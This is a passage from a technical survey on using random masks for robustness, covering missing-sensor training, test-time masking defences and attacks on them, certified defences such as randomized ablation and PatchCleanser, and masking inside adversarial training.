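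The comparison has two weaknesses. The winning classifier used logistic loss and the other used hinge loss, so the masks were not the only difference. Van der Maaten and colleagues also tuned the drop rate separately for each deletion level, using held-out images with the same share of missing pixels. Their conclusion that average-case training is the better choice is convincing for broken sensors, whose failure rate can be measured. It doesn't extend to an attacker who chooses which pixels to delete, because the test deleted pixels at random.

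### Occluded images

Image classifiers differ in how well they handle missing patches. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided ImageNet pictures into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and set a random selection to zero. With half the patches zeroed, a 50-layer residual network had 0.1% accuracy, while a vision transformer of about the same size had 70%. A larger transformer still had 37% accuracy with 90% of the patches zeroed.

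Because the transformer could recognise most objects from the remaining half, missing information can't explain why the residual network failed. The black squares themselves are a more likely cause, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, including along the squares' sharp edges. In the transformer, later layers concentrated on the visible patches. Naseer and colleagues also compared each network's final features before and after removing half the patches, and found a correlation of 0.13 for the residual network and 0.77 for the larger transformer.

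The test used already trained models, so it doesn't show what share of patches to mask during training. It also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because vision transformers typically train with heavy image augmentation, which may account for part of the gap.

### Missing sensors and table columns

The clearest evidence that training on masks helps comes from sensors. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) trained detectors on eight-channel recordings of earthquakes, borehole vibrations and machine faults. Training set each channel to zero with probability 0.2, without rescaling, and always kept at least one channel. The score is AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random event above a random non-event, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

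| Detector | Sensor dropout in training | All channels | 4 of 8 lost | 7 of 8 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large redundant network | No | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
| Large redundant network | Yes | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| Simple convolutional network | Yes | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |

The gain at four lost channels is large, even though training at this rate removes four or more channels from only about 6% of the recordings. Fewer than one in 10,000 training recordings lose seven channels, and the large network gained little at that level. The simple network did better than the large one, so tolerating missing sensors didn't require the built-in redundancy.

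With noise about three times as powerful as the signal, however, sensor dropout raised the large network's AUC from 0.603 to 0.899. The simple convolutional network, trained with the same sensor dropout, scored 0.512. Because the convolutional network failed with the same training recipe, the recipe is not sufficient by itself, though Kurosawa calls it the dominant cause of robustness to noise.

Gains are smaller on harder tasks. *PULSE* (2026) combines motion capture, muscle signals, eye tracking and motion sensors recorded during everyday activities. Dropping whole streams with probability 0.3 in training raised the score by 0.056 when motion capture was missing (p = 0.040) and by 0.074 when the motion sensors were missing (p = 0.093). With all streams present, the score changed by 0.019, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison used only five splits of the data and tested eight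 combinations of streams, so the individual p-values are weak evidence. More elaborate masks may not help. *Hypnos* (2026), a model of sleep recordings, splits its sensors into random groups that can't exchange information, so that no data go unused, but this worked only about as well as random dropout.

In tabular data, the usual difficulty is that the pattern of missing values changes between training and use, for example when a hospital stops recording a measurement. *MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) hid an extra 20% of the values during training, replaced them with learned markers, and rewarded correct and consistent predictions on the masked rows. The average AUCs below compare it with SAINT, a transformer of similar design, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on ten datasets where the chance that a value was missing depended partly on unseen values.

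| Missing in training | Missing in testing | MIRRAMS | SAINT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.912 |
| 0% | 30% | 0.879 | 0.818 | 0.752 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.874 | 0.853 | 0.856 |

Artificial masks help most when the training data are otherwise complete. The model's lead over SAINT shrinks from 6 points to 2 when both have trained on incomplete data.

Missing values in real data also have more structure than masks applied independently at random. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) builds several patterns into its training tables, including rows with most columns missing, values missing more often in one class, and columns filled in for only 1–10% of rows. Artificial masks that don't match the real pattern can lower accuracy. *MaskTab* (2026), a classifier for credit risk, learns partly by reconstructing hidden values. Its AUC rose by 1.14% when artificial masks were used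 only for reconstruction and the prediction task used only the values that were naturally missing. Lee and colleagues found that artificial masks improved prediction, so their effect probably depends on how much they hide and whether the pattern of missing values will change once the classifier is in use.

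## Masking at test time and the guarantees it gives

A classifier can also apply masks at test time, hiding a random part of each input before classifying it. The mask changes with each query, so an attacker can't know which features the classifier will use. Some defences rely only on this unpredictability, and several of them failed once attackers averaged over the randomness. Others classify many masked copies of the input and combine the answers by a rule that allows a proof of robustness. These proofs cover changes to a few pixels, a few words or a single patch, but not a faint change to the whole image.

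### Dropping pixels and units without a proof

In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained and tested networks on images with most of their colour values set to zero. On full CIFAR-10 images, a 110-layer residual network reached 93.9% accuracy. With 90% of the values dropped in both training and testing, the same architecture reached 81.1%. Drawing a new drop rate between 0% and 100% for each training image raised that to 83.0% and let the user choose the drop rate after training.

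They attacked these networks with PGD, averaging the gradient over ten random masks at each step. Accuracy under attack rose with the drop rate for L0, L2 and L∞ attacks. But ten masks are too few at this drop rate. Each colour value survives in one mask out of ten on average, and about 35% of the values (0.9¹⁰) survive in none. The averaged gradient is zero for those values, so the attack does not change them in that step. With 100 masks, the share would be about 0.003%. The L∞ results are therefore doubtful, especially since random masking gives a linear classifier no protection against L∞ attacks.

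Dropout can stay on at test time too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, dropped half the units of one layer at every prediction. On MNIST this lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and cut the success rate of a strong L2 attack from 100% to 13.89%. On CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded 43.33% of the time. The attacker knew the dropout rates but computed gradients from randomly sampled sub-networks. They attributed the defence's success to the large variation in those gradients, which an attacker could reduce by averaging more of them.

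*Random Mask* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2020) removes a random set of units once, before training, and keeps the same units out from then on, so nothing is random at test time. The masked network reached 90.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that PGD had altered to fool a different network, compared with 86.00% for an adversarially trained network and 7.56% for an ordinary one. This was mainly a black-box test, so it gives little evidence about white-box attacks.

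### Expectation over transformation

Against a randomised classifier, an attacker has to find one change that works under most of the random draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this by following the gradient of the average loss:

average gradient = E over m [ gradient of ℓ(f(m ⊙ (x + δ)), y) with respect to δ ]

In practice the attacker draws K masks at each step, computes the gradient under each, and averages the gradients. Suppose two masks are equally likely, and brightening a certain pixel raises the loss at a rate of 3 under one and lowers it at a rate of 1 under the other. The average rate is +1, so brightening the pixel raises the expected loss. An attack that samples one mask per step darkens the pixel half the time, while an attack that averages over both masks always brightens it. The same method works for any other source of randomness, including dropout, noise and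 random resizing.

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) took a trained network, randomly dropped units with probabilities that depended on the size of their outputs, and scaled up the rest. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the original evaluation used only attacks that took a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one reduced the pruned network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at an L∞ radius of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). The attack also required fixing a numerical fault that made some gradients explode. Even when a prediction counted as wrong only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy at the larger radius was below 10%.

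Two other randomised defences failed in the same study. One dropped random pixels and filled the gaps by smoothing, and the other resized and padded each image at random. EOT reduced the resizing defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although its designers had argued that attacking over a large number of random patterns was computationally impossible. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that researchers who propose a randomised defence have since had to include checks of this kind.

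### How many samples an attack needs

A recent defence shows that EOT is not enough if it uses too few samples. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) freezes an adversarially trained network, adds Gaussian noise to the input, and trains small extra modules inside the network to withstand attacks under that noise. After training, it also puts a smoothing filter in front of the network. The classifier answers from a single noisy copy of the input, without voting over several copies, and has no certificate.

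On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the frozen network had 46.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the full defence, accuracy was 76.11% under AutoAttack's version for randomised classifiers and 82.31% on clean images. Taken at face value, this small network beats MeanSparse, which is deterministic and reached 75.28%. The tests were fairly thorough by current standards. They used 20 gradient samples per step on CIFAR-10, attacked the whole system including the filter, and measured accuracy in the PGD tests over 16 fresh noise draws per image. Accuracy was 75.69% under a score-based attack, which needs no gradients, and 75.81% under another whose changes were computed with the noise switched off.

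The gradients give a reason for doubt. If μ is the true average gradient and V is the mean squared distance of single gradients from it, then averaging K independent samples leaves a relative squared error of

V / (K‖μ‖²)

Ye and colleagues measured the cosine between gradients from different noise draws, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Without the filter, it averaged 0.00095. If the gradients have similar lengths, V/‖μ‖² is then roughly 1,050. With 20 samples, the squared error is about 50 times the squared length of the gradient the attacker wants, and the two become equal at about 1,000 samples. For the same network with noise but without the trained modules, the average cosine was 0.43, so 20 samples reduce the squared error to about 7% of the squared gradient length.

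This is a rough estimate from 100 images, and repeated attack steps average out some of the error, but the accuracies follow the expected pattern. Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.90% with 5 samples to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30, and was still falling. With the filter, it fell only from 80.49% with 5 samples to 79.67% with 30, either because the filter makes the network more robust or because it makes the gradient even harder to estimate. A test with a thousand samples per step would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone runs that test, the 76.11% is best treated as a loose upper bound.

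### Randomized ablation

A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any attack. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k randomly chosen pixels of an image, remove the others, and classify what is left. The final answer is the class with the most votes over all possible choices of k pixels. They train the base classifier on images masked at the same rate.

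The proof is short. Suppose the image has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them, by any amount. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the k pixels to keep, and C(d−ρ, k) of them include no changed pixel. The chance that a random mask misses every change is therefore

C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k)

When a mask misses every change, the clean and attacked images look identical after masking, so the base classifier gives the same answer for both. Only the other masks can produce different votes. Their share is

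Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k)

so no class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote. If the top class has a share of more than 0.5 + Δ on the clean image, it keeps a majority after any allowed attack.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. These are the figures for k = 45:

| Pixels changed | Masks that miss every change | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 62.2% | 87.8% |
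| 11 | 52.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 48.9% | Over 100% |

The top class needs about 0.88 of the vote to be safe against 8 changed pixels. This rule cannot guarantee safety against 12 changed pixels, even if the vote is unanimous, because more than half the masks would leave at least one of them visible.

The same formula shows why the method gives no guarantee against an L∞ attack. Such an attack can change every pixel, so ρ equals d, no mask misses the changes, and Δ is 1. This holds even if each change is tiny, because the proof depends only on the number of changed pixels.

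Nobody can count the votes exactly, because there are more than 10⁷⁰ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784. Levine and Feizi picked the top class from 1,000 random masks, then used 10,000 more to compute a lower bound on that class's share of the votes, with 95% confidence. If the class wins 9,000 of those 10,000 votes, the bound is about 0.895, which is enough to certify the prediction against changes to 8 pixels but not 9.

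The number of pixels kept has to balance two effects. Keeping more of them makes the base classifier more accurate, but also makes it likelier that a mask includes a changed pixel. On MNIST, the median certificate (the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half the test images are certified) peaked at k = 40 and 45:

| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32% | None |
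| 20 | 90.29% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 pixels |

The loss of accuracy is larger on photographs. On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of 1,024 pixels gave a median certificate of 7 pixels and an accuracy of 78.25%, compared with 93.02% for the undefended network. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels and an accuracy of 61.00%, compared with 76.15% for the undefended network. The ImageNet test used only 400 images.

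Levine and Feizi's base classifiers also overfitted, which surprised them because a network hardly ever receives the same masked image twice. On CIFAR-10 with 75 pixels kept, the base classifier was 99.33% accurate on masked training images and 74.08% on masked test images. They doubled the number of colour channels to give removed pixels a code unlike any colour. Using the average colour instead reduced accuracy by only about half a point.

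They also ran an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. It needed a median of 31 pixels to defeat the masked vote on MNIST and 9 to defeat an ordinary network, according to figures they took from earlier work. A network adversarially trained against L∞ attacks could be defeated with a median of only 4, apparently because training against small changes to every pixel had made it more vulnerable to large changes to a few.

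### Tighter certificates for changed pixels

Requiring the top class to keep more than half the vote is stricter than necessary, because that class only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. An attack can take at most Δ from the top class and add at most Δ to another, so a lead of more than 2Δ is enough. Suppose the top class has 80% of the vote and the runner-up has 3%. For 8 changed pixels on MNIST, 2Δ is 75.6 percentage points, so the lead of 77 points is enough even though 80% is below the 87.8% threshold in the table.

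In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) refined this rule slightly by using the fact that every vote share is a whole number of masks divided by the total. They proved that, given the vote shares, no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the base classifier. Further progress would need better base classifiers or a different scheme. They also certified that the true class stays among the top few answers, which suits search and recommendation. On ImageNet, the true class provably stayed in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker could change any 5 pixels.

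Other schemes avoid random sampling, so their guarantees hold with certainty. In one that Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed in 2023, the classifier casts one vote for each group of pixels, and each pixel belongs to only one group. A changed pixel can then affect only one vote. If there are 60 groups and the top class leads by 45 votes to 10, changing 17 pixels can at worst narrow the lead to 28 to 27, so the answer stays the same. The classifier in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) stores labelled boxes instead of taking votes. Each box gives a range of allowed values for every pixel, and the classifier picks the box that the image could enter by changing the fewest pixels.

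| Method on MNIST | Median certificate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation | 8 pixels | 95% confidence |
| Ablation with the analysis by Jia and colleagues | 10 pixels | 95% confidence |
| Separate pixel groups | 9 to 12 pixels | Certain |
| Labelled boxes | 13 pixels | Certain |

The boxes need far less computation than thousands of votes, but Pal and colleagues found them hard to train on anything more complicated than MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures. One can also verify an ordinary network directly, by computing bounds on its output over every allowed change. Such bounds work best on convex sets of changes, but the set of all changes to a few pixels isn't convex. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) worked out the smallest convex set that contains it and how to compute exact bounds for a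 linear function over that set. This made the leading verifier about three times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

### Masked words

The ablation proof doesn't depend on the features being pixels, so it also works for words. Zeng and colleagues applied it to text in 2023 by replacing random words with the mask token that language models are already trained with. The attacker may swap up to ρ words for any others. If 90% of a 50-word text is masked, 5 words remain visible. If the attacker changes 5 words, the visible words include none of the changed ones 57.7% of the time, so the top class needs 92.3% of the vote to guarantee the prediction.

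News articles turn out to be recognisable from very few words. *MaskPure* (2024) gives these results for Zeng and colleagues' method on AG News, which sorts news items by topic:

| Words masked | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 word |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 words |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 words |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 words |

These certificates use a tighter formula than the image certificates. Some of the masks that include a changed word already produced the wrong answer, so the top class has no votes there to lose. It therefore loses at most βΔ, where β is its share of the vote among the masks that include a changed word. β depends on which words the attacker changes, but the method substitutes the top class's overall vote share. An attacker who picks the most informative words could make β higher than this, so the tighter figures are partly estimates. In the 50-word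 example, the substitution lowers the required share from 92.3% to 86.7%.

The guarantee allows any substitute word, so it is broader than the one in *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which covers only swaps between synonyms. But changing a single word, such as the "not" in a film review, can reverse the correct label, and the certificate would then guarantee the wrong answer. This is less likely with topic labels than with sentiment labels.

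Later work has applied the idea to other tasks and attacks. *RobustMask* (2025) fine-tunes a search ranking model on masked text to keep altered words from pushing a document up the results. Inserted words need a different method, because one insertion shifts every word after it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certificates against insertions and added suffixes. These certificates rely on deleting words at random instead of masking them.

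### PatchCleanser's double masking

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, changes too many pixels for randomized ablation to work. A 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image changes 1,024 pixels, and a mask that keeps 1,000 random pixels would hide every changed pixel only about once in a billion draws. But the pixels of a patch lie together, so a single square mask can hide them all. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this fact in a defence that works with any image classifier.

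The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so for every possible position, at least one mask must cover the whole patch. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. In a row of 6 pixels with a patch 2 pixels wide and s = 2, masks of width 3 starting at positions 0, 2 and 3 are enough. For the 32-pixel patch, a 6 × 6 grid of masks needs squares 64 pixels wide, each hiding 8% of the image. A 3 × 3 grid needs far fewer predictions, but its masks are 96 pixels wide and each hides 18%.

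Classification then takes up to two rounds:

```
classify the image under each mask in turn
if all answers agree:
    return that answer
for each mask whose answer differs from the majority:
    keep that mask and add every mask in turn as a second one
    if all these answers agree:
        return that answer
return the majority answer from the first round
```

The second round checks whether a dissenting answer stays the same under further masking. A simple vote wouldn't be safe, because only one of the 36 masks may cover the patch, and the attacker can influence the other 35 answers.

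The guarantee requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The tester can check this condition. Suppose it holds and an attacker adds a patch. At least one mask covers the patch completely, and with that mask applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one. The classifier therefore gives the correct label at least once in the first round. The procedure can end in three ways.

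- All first-round answers agree. One of them is correct, so they all are.
- A dissenting answer survives the second round. If it were wrong, the second round would still include a mask that covers the patch. With the patch hidden, the image is a clean image under two masks, and the classifier answers correctly. The second-round answers would then disagree, and the wrong answer would not survive.
- No dissenter survives, and the majority answer stands. If the majority were wrong, the mask covering the patch would be a dissenter with the correct answer. All its second-round answers would be correct too, because the patch is already hidden, so the procedure would have returned that answer earlier.

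A wrong answer is therefore impossible, however the attacker designs and places the patch. Unlike the ablation certificate, this one involves no sampling and holds with certainty. It assumes that the patch is no larger than the defender allowed for. The check also needs the true label, so certified accuracy is measured on a labelled test set and doesn't guarantee the answer on a new image.

On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Earlier certified defences that recovered the correct label reached about 55% clean accuracy at best, mostly because they relied on networks that process small regions separately. Another earlier method worked with any classifier but could only detect an attack, so an attacker could keep triggering detection and prevent it from ever returning a label.

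A clean image usually needs only the first round of 36 predictions, though the worst case takes many hundreds. *PatchCURE* (2023) saves computation by applying the masks to a network's intermediate features instead of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels and still treats PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for images with one label.

### Training on the defence's own masks

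With 36 masks there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs of a mask with itself, so certifying an image requires 666 correct predictions. If each prediction had a 99.9% chance of being correct and errors were independent, all 666 would be correct on only 51% of images. Real errors tend to occur on the same images, which raises that share, but an image still loses its certificate if one badly placed mask causes a wrong prediction.

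Traffic signs are a hard case because a small symbol in the middle determines the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German road signs in 43 classes, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. A small convolutional network with ordinary training misclassified about 3% of signs under a single mask near the border, but 50% to 59% under each of the four central masks. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

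Their remedy leaves the defence alone and changes the training. Every training image is hidden behind two masks drawn from the defence's own set, and half the time the first mask comes from the central 4 × 4 block of the grid. Because the classification procedure and the check stay the same, the proof still applies. These are the results for a 50-layer residual network:

| | Ordinary training | Mask-aware training |
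|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean images, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Attacked images, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Attacked images, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under attack because the network misclassified many masked images. Mask-aware training raised certified accuracy by 55 points and lowered the defended network's clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

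Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once. Sampling error on 2,000 images is only about a point, and a second training run might give a somewhat different figure from 60.0%, but neither limit is large enough to cast doubt on a gain of this size. The 85.7% is less reliable because the attack optimised its patches against the undefended network, and a patch designed to defeat both rounds of masking could lower accuracy further. Accuracy against the worst possible patch lies between 60.0% and 85.7% on these images. All the patches were digital, so the effects of printing, lighting and viewing angle remain untested.

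The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the new training, because the baseline in the traffic-sign study was trained without masks. PatchCleanser had fine-tuned its classifiers with cutout, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already looked for better ways to train classifiers for this defence. Some of the 55 points would probably have come from ordinary cutout, but the study doesn't measure how many.

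Hiding the digits on speed-limit signs during training may also teach the network to guess from the surroundings. The visible edge of a digit is good evidence anywhere, but a background cue might hold only within this dataset. The certificate doesn't show which kind of cue the network used, because it only establishes that the answer is correct under every pair of masks. Testing the network on signs photographed in other places would show which cues it relies on.

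## Using masks inside adversarial training

Adversarial training can also use masks to hide part of the image, part of the perturbation, part of the gradient that the attack follows, or some of the network's units. Masking the image or the network makes the classifier's task harder, while masking the perturbation or the gradient weakens the attack. A weaker attack can still help if it is used only early in training.

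### Where each mask enters the PGD loop

```
for each batch (x, y):
    x ← x with a part blanked or replaced           (image mask)
    u ← random choice of units to keep               (unit mask)
    δ ← random values, uniform between −ε and ε
    repeat K times:
        δ ← δ with some patches set to zero          (perturbation mask)
        g ← gradient of ℓ(f_θ,u(x + δ), y) with respect to δ,
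            leaving out some attention layers        (gradient mask)
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g), then project and clip
    θ ← θ − η · gradient of ℓ(f_θ,u(x + δ), y) with respect to θ
```

Here f_θ,u is the network with only the units in u switched on. A real training run would use only one or two of these four masks. In this loop, the attack can still change the blanked part of the image by up to ε. If those pixels will be missing when the classifier is used, the mask should multiply x + δ instead, so that the attack can't change them.

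The image mask and the unit mask have to stay the same from the start of the attack to the weight update. For example, if a linear classifier has half its features hidden at random, a one-step L∞ attack starting from δ = 0 changes only the visible features, because the hidden ones have zero gradient. If the update uses the same mask, every change lowers the margin, and the average drop is ε‖w‖₁/2, the most that any attack could achieve on the masked input. If the update draws a new mask, a feature contributes to the drop only when it is visible under both masks, which happens a quarter of the time. The average drop is then ε‖w‖₁/4, so the classifier trains against an attack half as strong as intended.

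The alternative is to average the gradient over many masks at each step, as expectation over transformation does. That changes the objective:

fixed mask: E over m [ max over δ of ℓ(f(m ⊙ (x + δ)), y) ]

averaged masks: max over δ of E over m [ ℓ(f(m ⊙ (x + δ)), y) ]

An attacker can tailor δ to a fixed mask, so the fixed-mask loss is never smaller than the averaged one. Fixing the mask also takes less computation, since averaging over ten masks needs ten gradients per step. Averaging makes sense mainly for a classifier that will still draw random masks after training, because its attacker won't know the mask in advance.

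### Cutout and CutMix

Rice and colleagues found that cutout, which blanks a square in each training image, did not improve peak robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their 18-layer network peaked at 53.3% with the best square width, 14 pixels, the same as without cutout.

A year later, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got clear gains from similar masks. Besides cutout, they tried CutMix, which fills the hole with a piece of another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. They trained a wide residual network with the TRADES loss and tested it at 8/255, with and without weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the parameters.

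| Training images | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly shifted crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | About 52.5% | 57.50% |

The two groups agree that masking the image doesn't raise peak robust accuracy without averaging. Averaging added about five points with CutMix but less than one with crops alone.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating the averaged network as an approximate ensemble of snapshots from a single run. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so including more of them eventually hurts performance. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level after the learning rate drops, and the snapshots still make different mistakes. On the 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others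 made. Cutout still allowed some robust overfitting, and it benefited less from averaging.

They also tested the ensemble explanation by averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks. This raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points with CutMix and 1.3 with crops. The explanation seems sound, though the weight-averaged CutMix network did better than the ensemble and needs no extra computation at inference.

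Cutout and CutMix both worked best with squares 20 pixels wide, which cover 39% of a CIFAR-10 image when they lie fully inside it. MixUp, which blends two whole images, gained only 0.9 points and worked best when the blend was slight. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine local detail, while pasting or blanking a square leaves the detail outside it intact.

CutMix also improved robust accuracy against L2 attacks, from 72.56% to 76.12%, and in a much larger network under L∞ attacks, from 57.17% to 60.07%. An 18-layer network gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, so small networks may not have enough capacity for both. On SVHN the gain was only half a point, perhaps because the photographs often contain several digits and a pasted square can easily add another.

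### Masking the perturbation or the gradient

Vision transformers are hard to train adversarially, at least on small datasets. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that without a cap on the length of the gradient in each weight update, gradients exploded at the start of training and two of three transformers stayed at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance. They also designed two masks that weaken the attack early in training and then fade out.

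Before each PGD step, perturbation random masking sets the perturbation to zero on a random share k of the patches, then takes the usual step everywhere. k falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 5 to 20 of 40 epochs, after which training continues with ordinary PGD.

At k = 1 every patch returns to zero before each step, so ten steps of 2/255 leave a change of only 2/255. At k = 0.5 a patch keeps only the steps since its last reset. If the gradient keeps the same sign throughout, these are the odds for a pixel after ten steps:

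| Final change | Chance at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1 in 2 |
| 4/255 | 1 in 4 |
| 6/255 | 1 in 8 |
| 8/255 | 1 in 8 |

The average is 3.75/255, less than half the radius. The mask therefore acts much like a radius that grows over the first epochs.

Attention random dropping changes the direction of the attack instead. A transformer block adds an attention layer's output A(z) to its input z, giving A(z) + z. Backpropagation normally multiplies the gradient by ∂A/∂z + 1. Mo and colleagues multiply it by u · ∂A/∂z + 1, where u is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. When u is 0, the gradient still flows along the direct path but omits the attention layer's response. The forward pass stays the same, and p also falls from 1 to 0. They draw u once per batch but redraw the patch mask at every PGD step, which does no harm here because the purpose is to weaken the attack.

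These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Swin is a transformer that limits attention to local windows, and ConViT is a transformer whose attention layers start out behaving like convolutions.

| Network | Plain PGD training | Attention dropping | Perturbation masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.06% | 49.65% | 50.01% | 50.03% |
| Swin-S | 44.88% | 46.04% | 46.01% | 46.17% |
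| Swin-B | 46.89% | 44.38% | 47.25% | 47.50% |
| ConViT-B | 34.21% | 49.16% | 49.28% | 49.33% |

ConViT-B gained 15 points, but its plain training run had gone badly, reaching a clean accuracy of 61.54%, compared with 83.16% for ViT-B. Using both masks raised ConViT-B's clean accuracy to 85.80%. The two smaller ConViT networks showed the same pattern. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, plain training of ConViT-B went well and the masks added only 2.6 points. The masks seem to help mainly when training is unstable, and they add about a point when it is already stable.

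Even that point is a little uncertain. Mo and colleagues picked the best of four fade-out lengths for each masked network and gave no error bars, so some of the gain may come from the selection. However, perturbation masking helped all ten networks they tried on CIFAR-10, which suggests the effect is real. Attention dropping by itself made Swin-B 2.5 points worse. Their main comparison also lacks a run that only raises the radius over the first epochs, which would show whether the random patches matter.

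On ImageNet, the two masks together raised ViT-B's accuracy from 28.81% to 34.62% with ten epochs of training. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists two later recipes that brought the same architecture to about 50% with 300 epochs, so training for longer matters much more than easing the model into training.

### Input dropout in one-step training

A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to make FGSM's attacks weak instead of learning to withstand strong ones. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) saw this on ImageNet and MNIST, but one of their MNIST networks, which dropped 20% of its input features during training, was largely unaffected. They then trained the same architecture without input dropout and tested both networks at an L∞ radius of 0.3.

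| | With input dropout | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error under FGSM | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| Error under FGSM after a small random step | 11.1% | 40.6% |
| Highest error under FGSM examples made on other networks | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| FGSM's loss as a share of a strong attack's loss | 8% | 1% |

The network without input dropout does better against plain FGSM, but adding a small random step before the gradient step shows that it is still vulnerable. After adversarial training, FGSM examples generated against this network were nearly harmless, reaching 1% of the loss that a many-step attack could reach, down from 23% before. With input dropout, the share fell from 25% to 8%, so dropout reduced the problem but did not remove it.

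Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the random mask makes the training perturbations more varied. The network seldom receives the same input twice, so it can't distort its loss around each exact image. Dropping units in later layers did not have this benefit.

Adding input dropout to their three other MNIST architectures helped only marginally and slowed training. They left it out of their ImageNet networks because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy there considerably. Robustness is also unusually easy to achieve on MNIST. When they rounded every pixel to black or white, a network with no adversarial training had at most 11.4% error under a white-box attack with many steps. Both white-box attacks in the table take a single gradient step, so the 11.1% is weak evidence of robustness to PGD. Today a random start or a second attack step is a safer choice than input dropout.

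Dropout inside the network may help simply by reducing overfitting. Xu and colleagues trained a 36-layer transformer on ImageNet and found that raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.25 increased accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 44.0% to 48.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.4% to 71.5%. With other settings improved, raising the rate further from 0.25 to 0.35 made almost no difference.

### Matching dropout in pyramid adversarial training

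When training uses both clean and attacked images, dropout is usually switched off for generating the attacks and for training on the attacked images. The clean images then update random parts of the network, while the attacked images update all of it. Because the classifier uses the whole network after training, the attacked images influence it more, which lowers its accuracy on clean images.

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, use one draw of dropped units and skipped layers for the clean pass, the attack and the attacked pass. Their aim is accuracy on clean and unfamiliar images, not resistance to attackers, and their attack suits that aim. It adds up changes at three scales:

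x_adv = x + 20·δ₃₂ + 10·δ₁₆ + δ₁, clipped to the valid range

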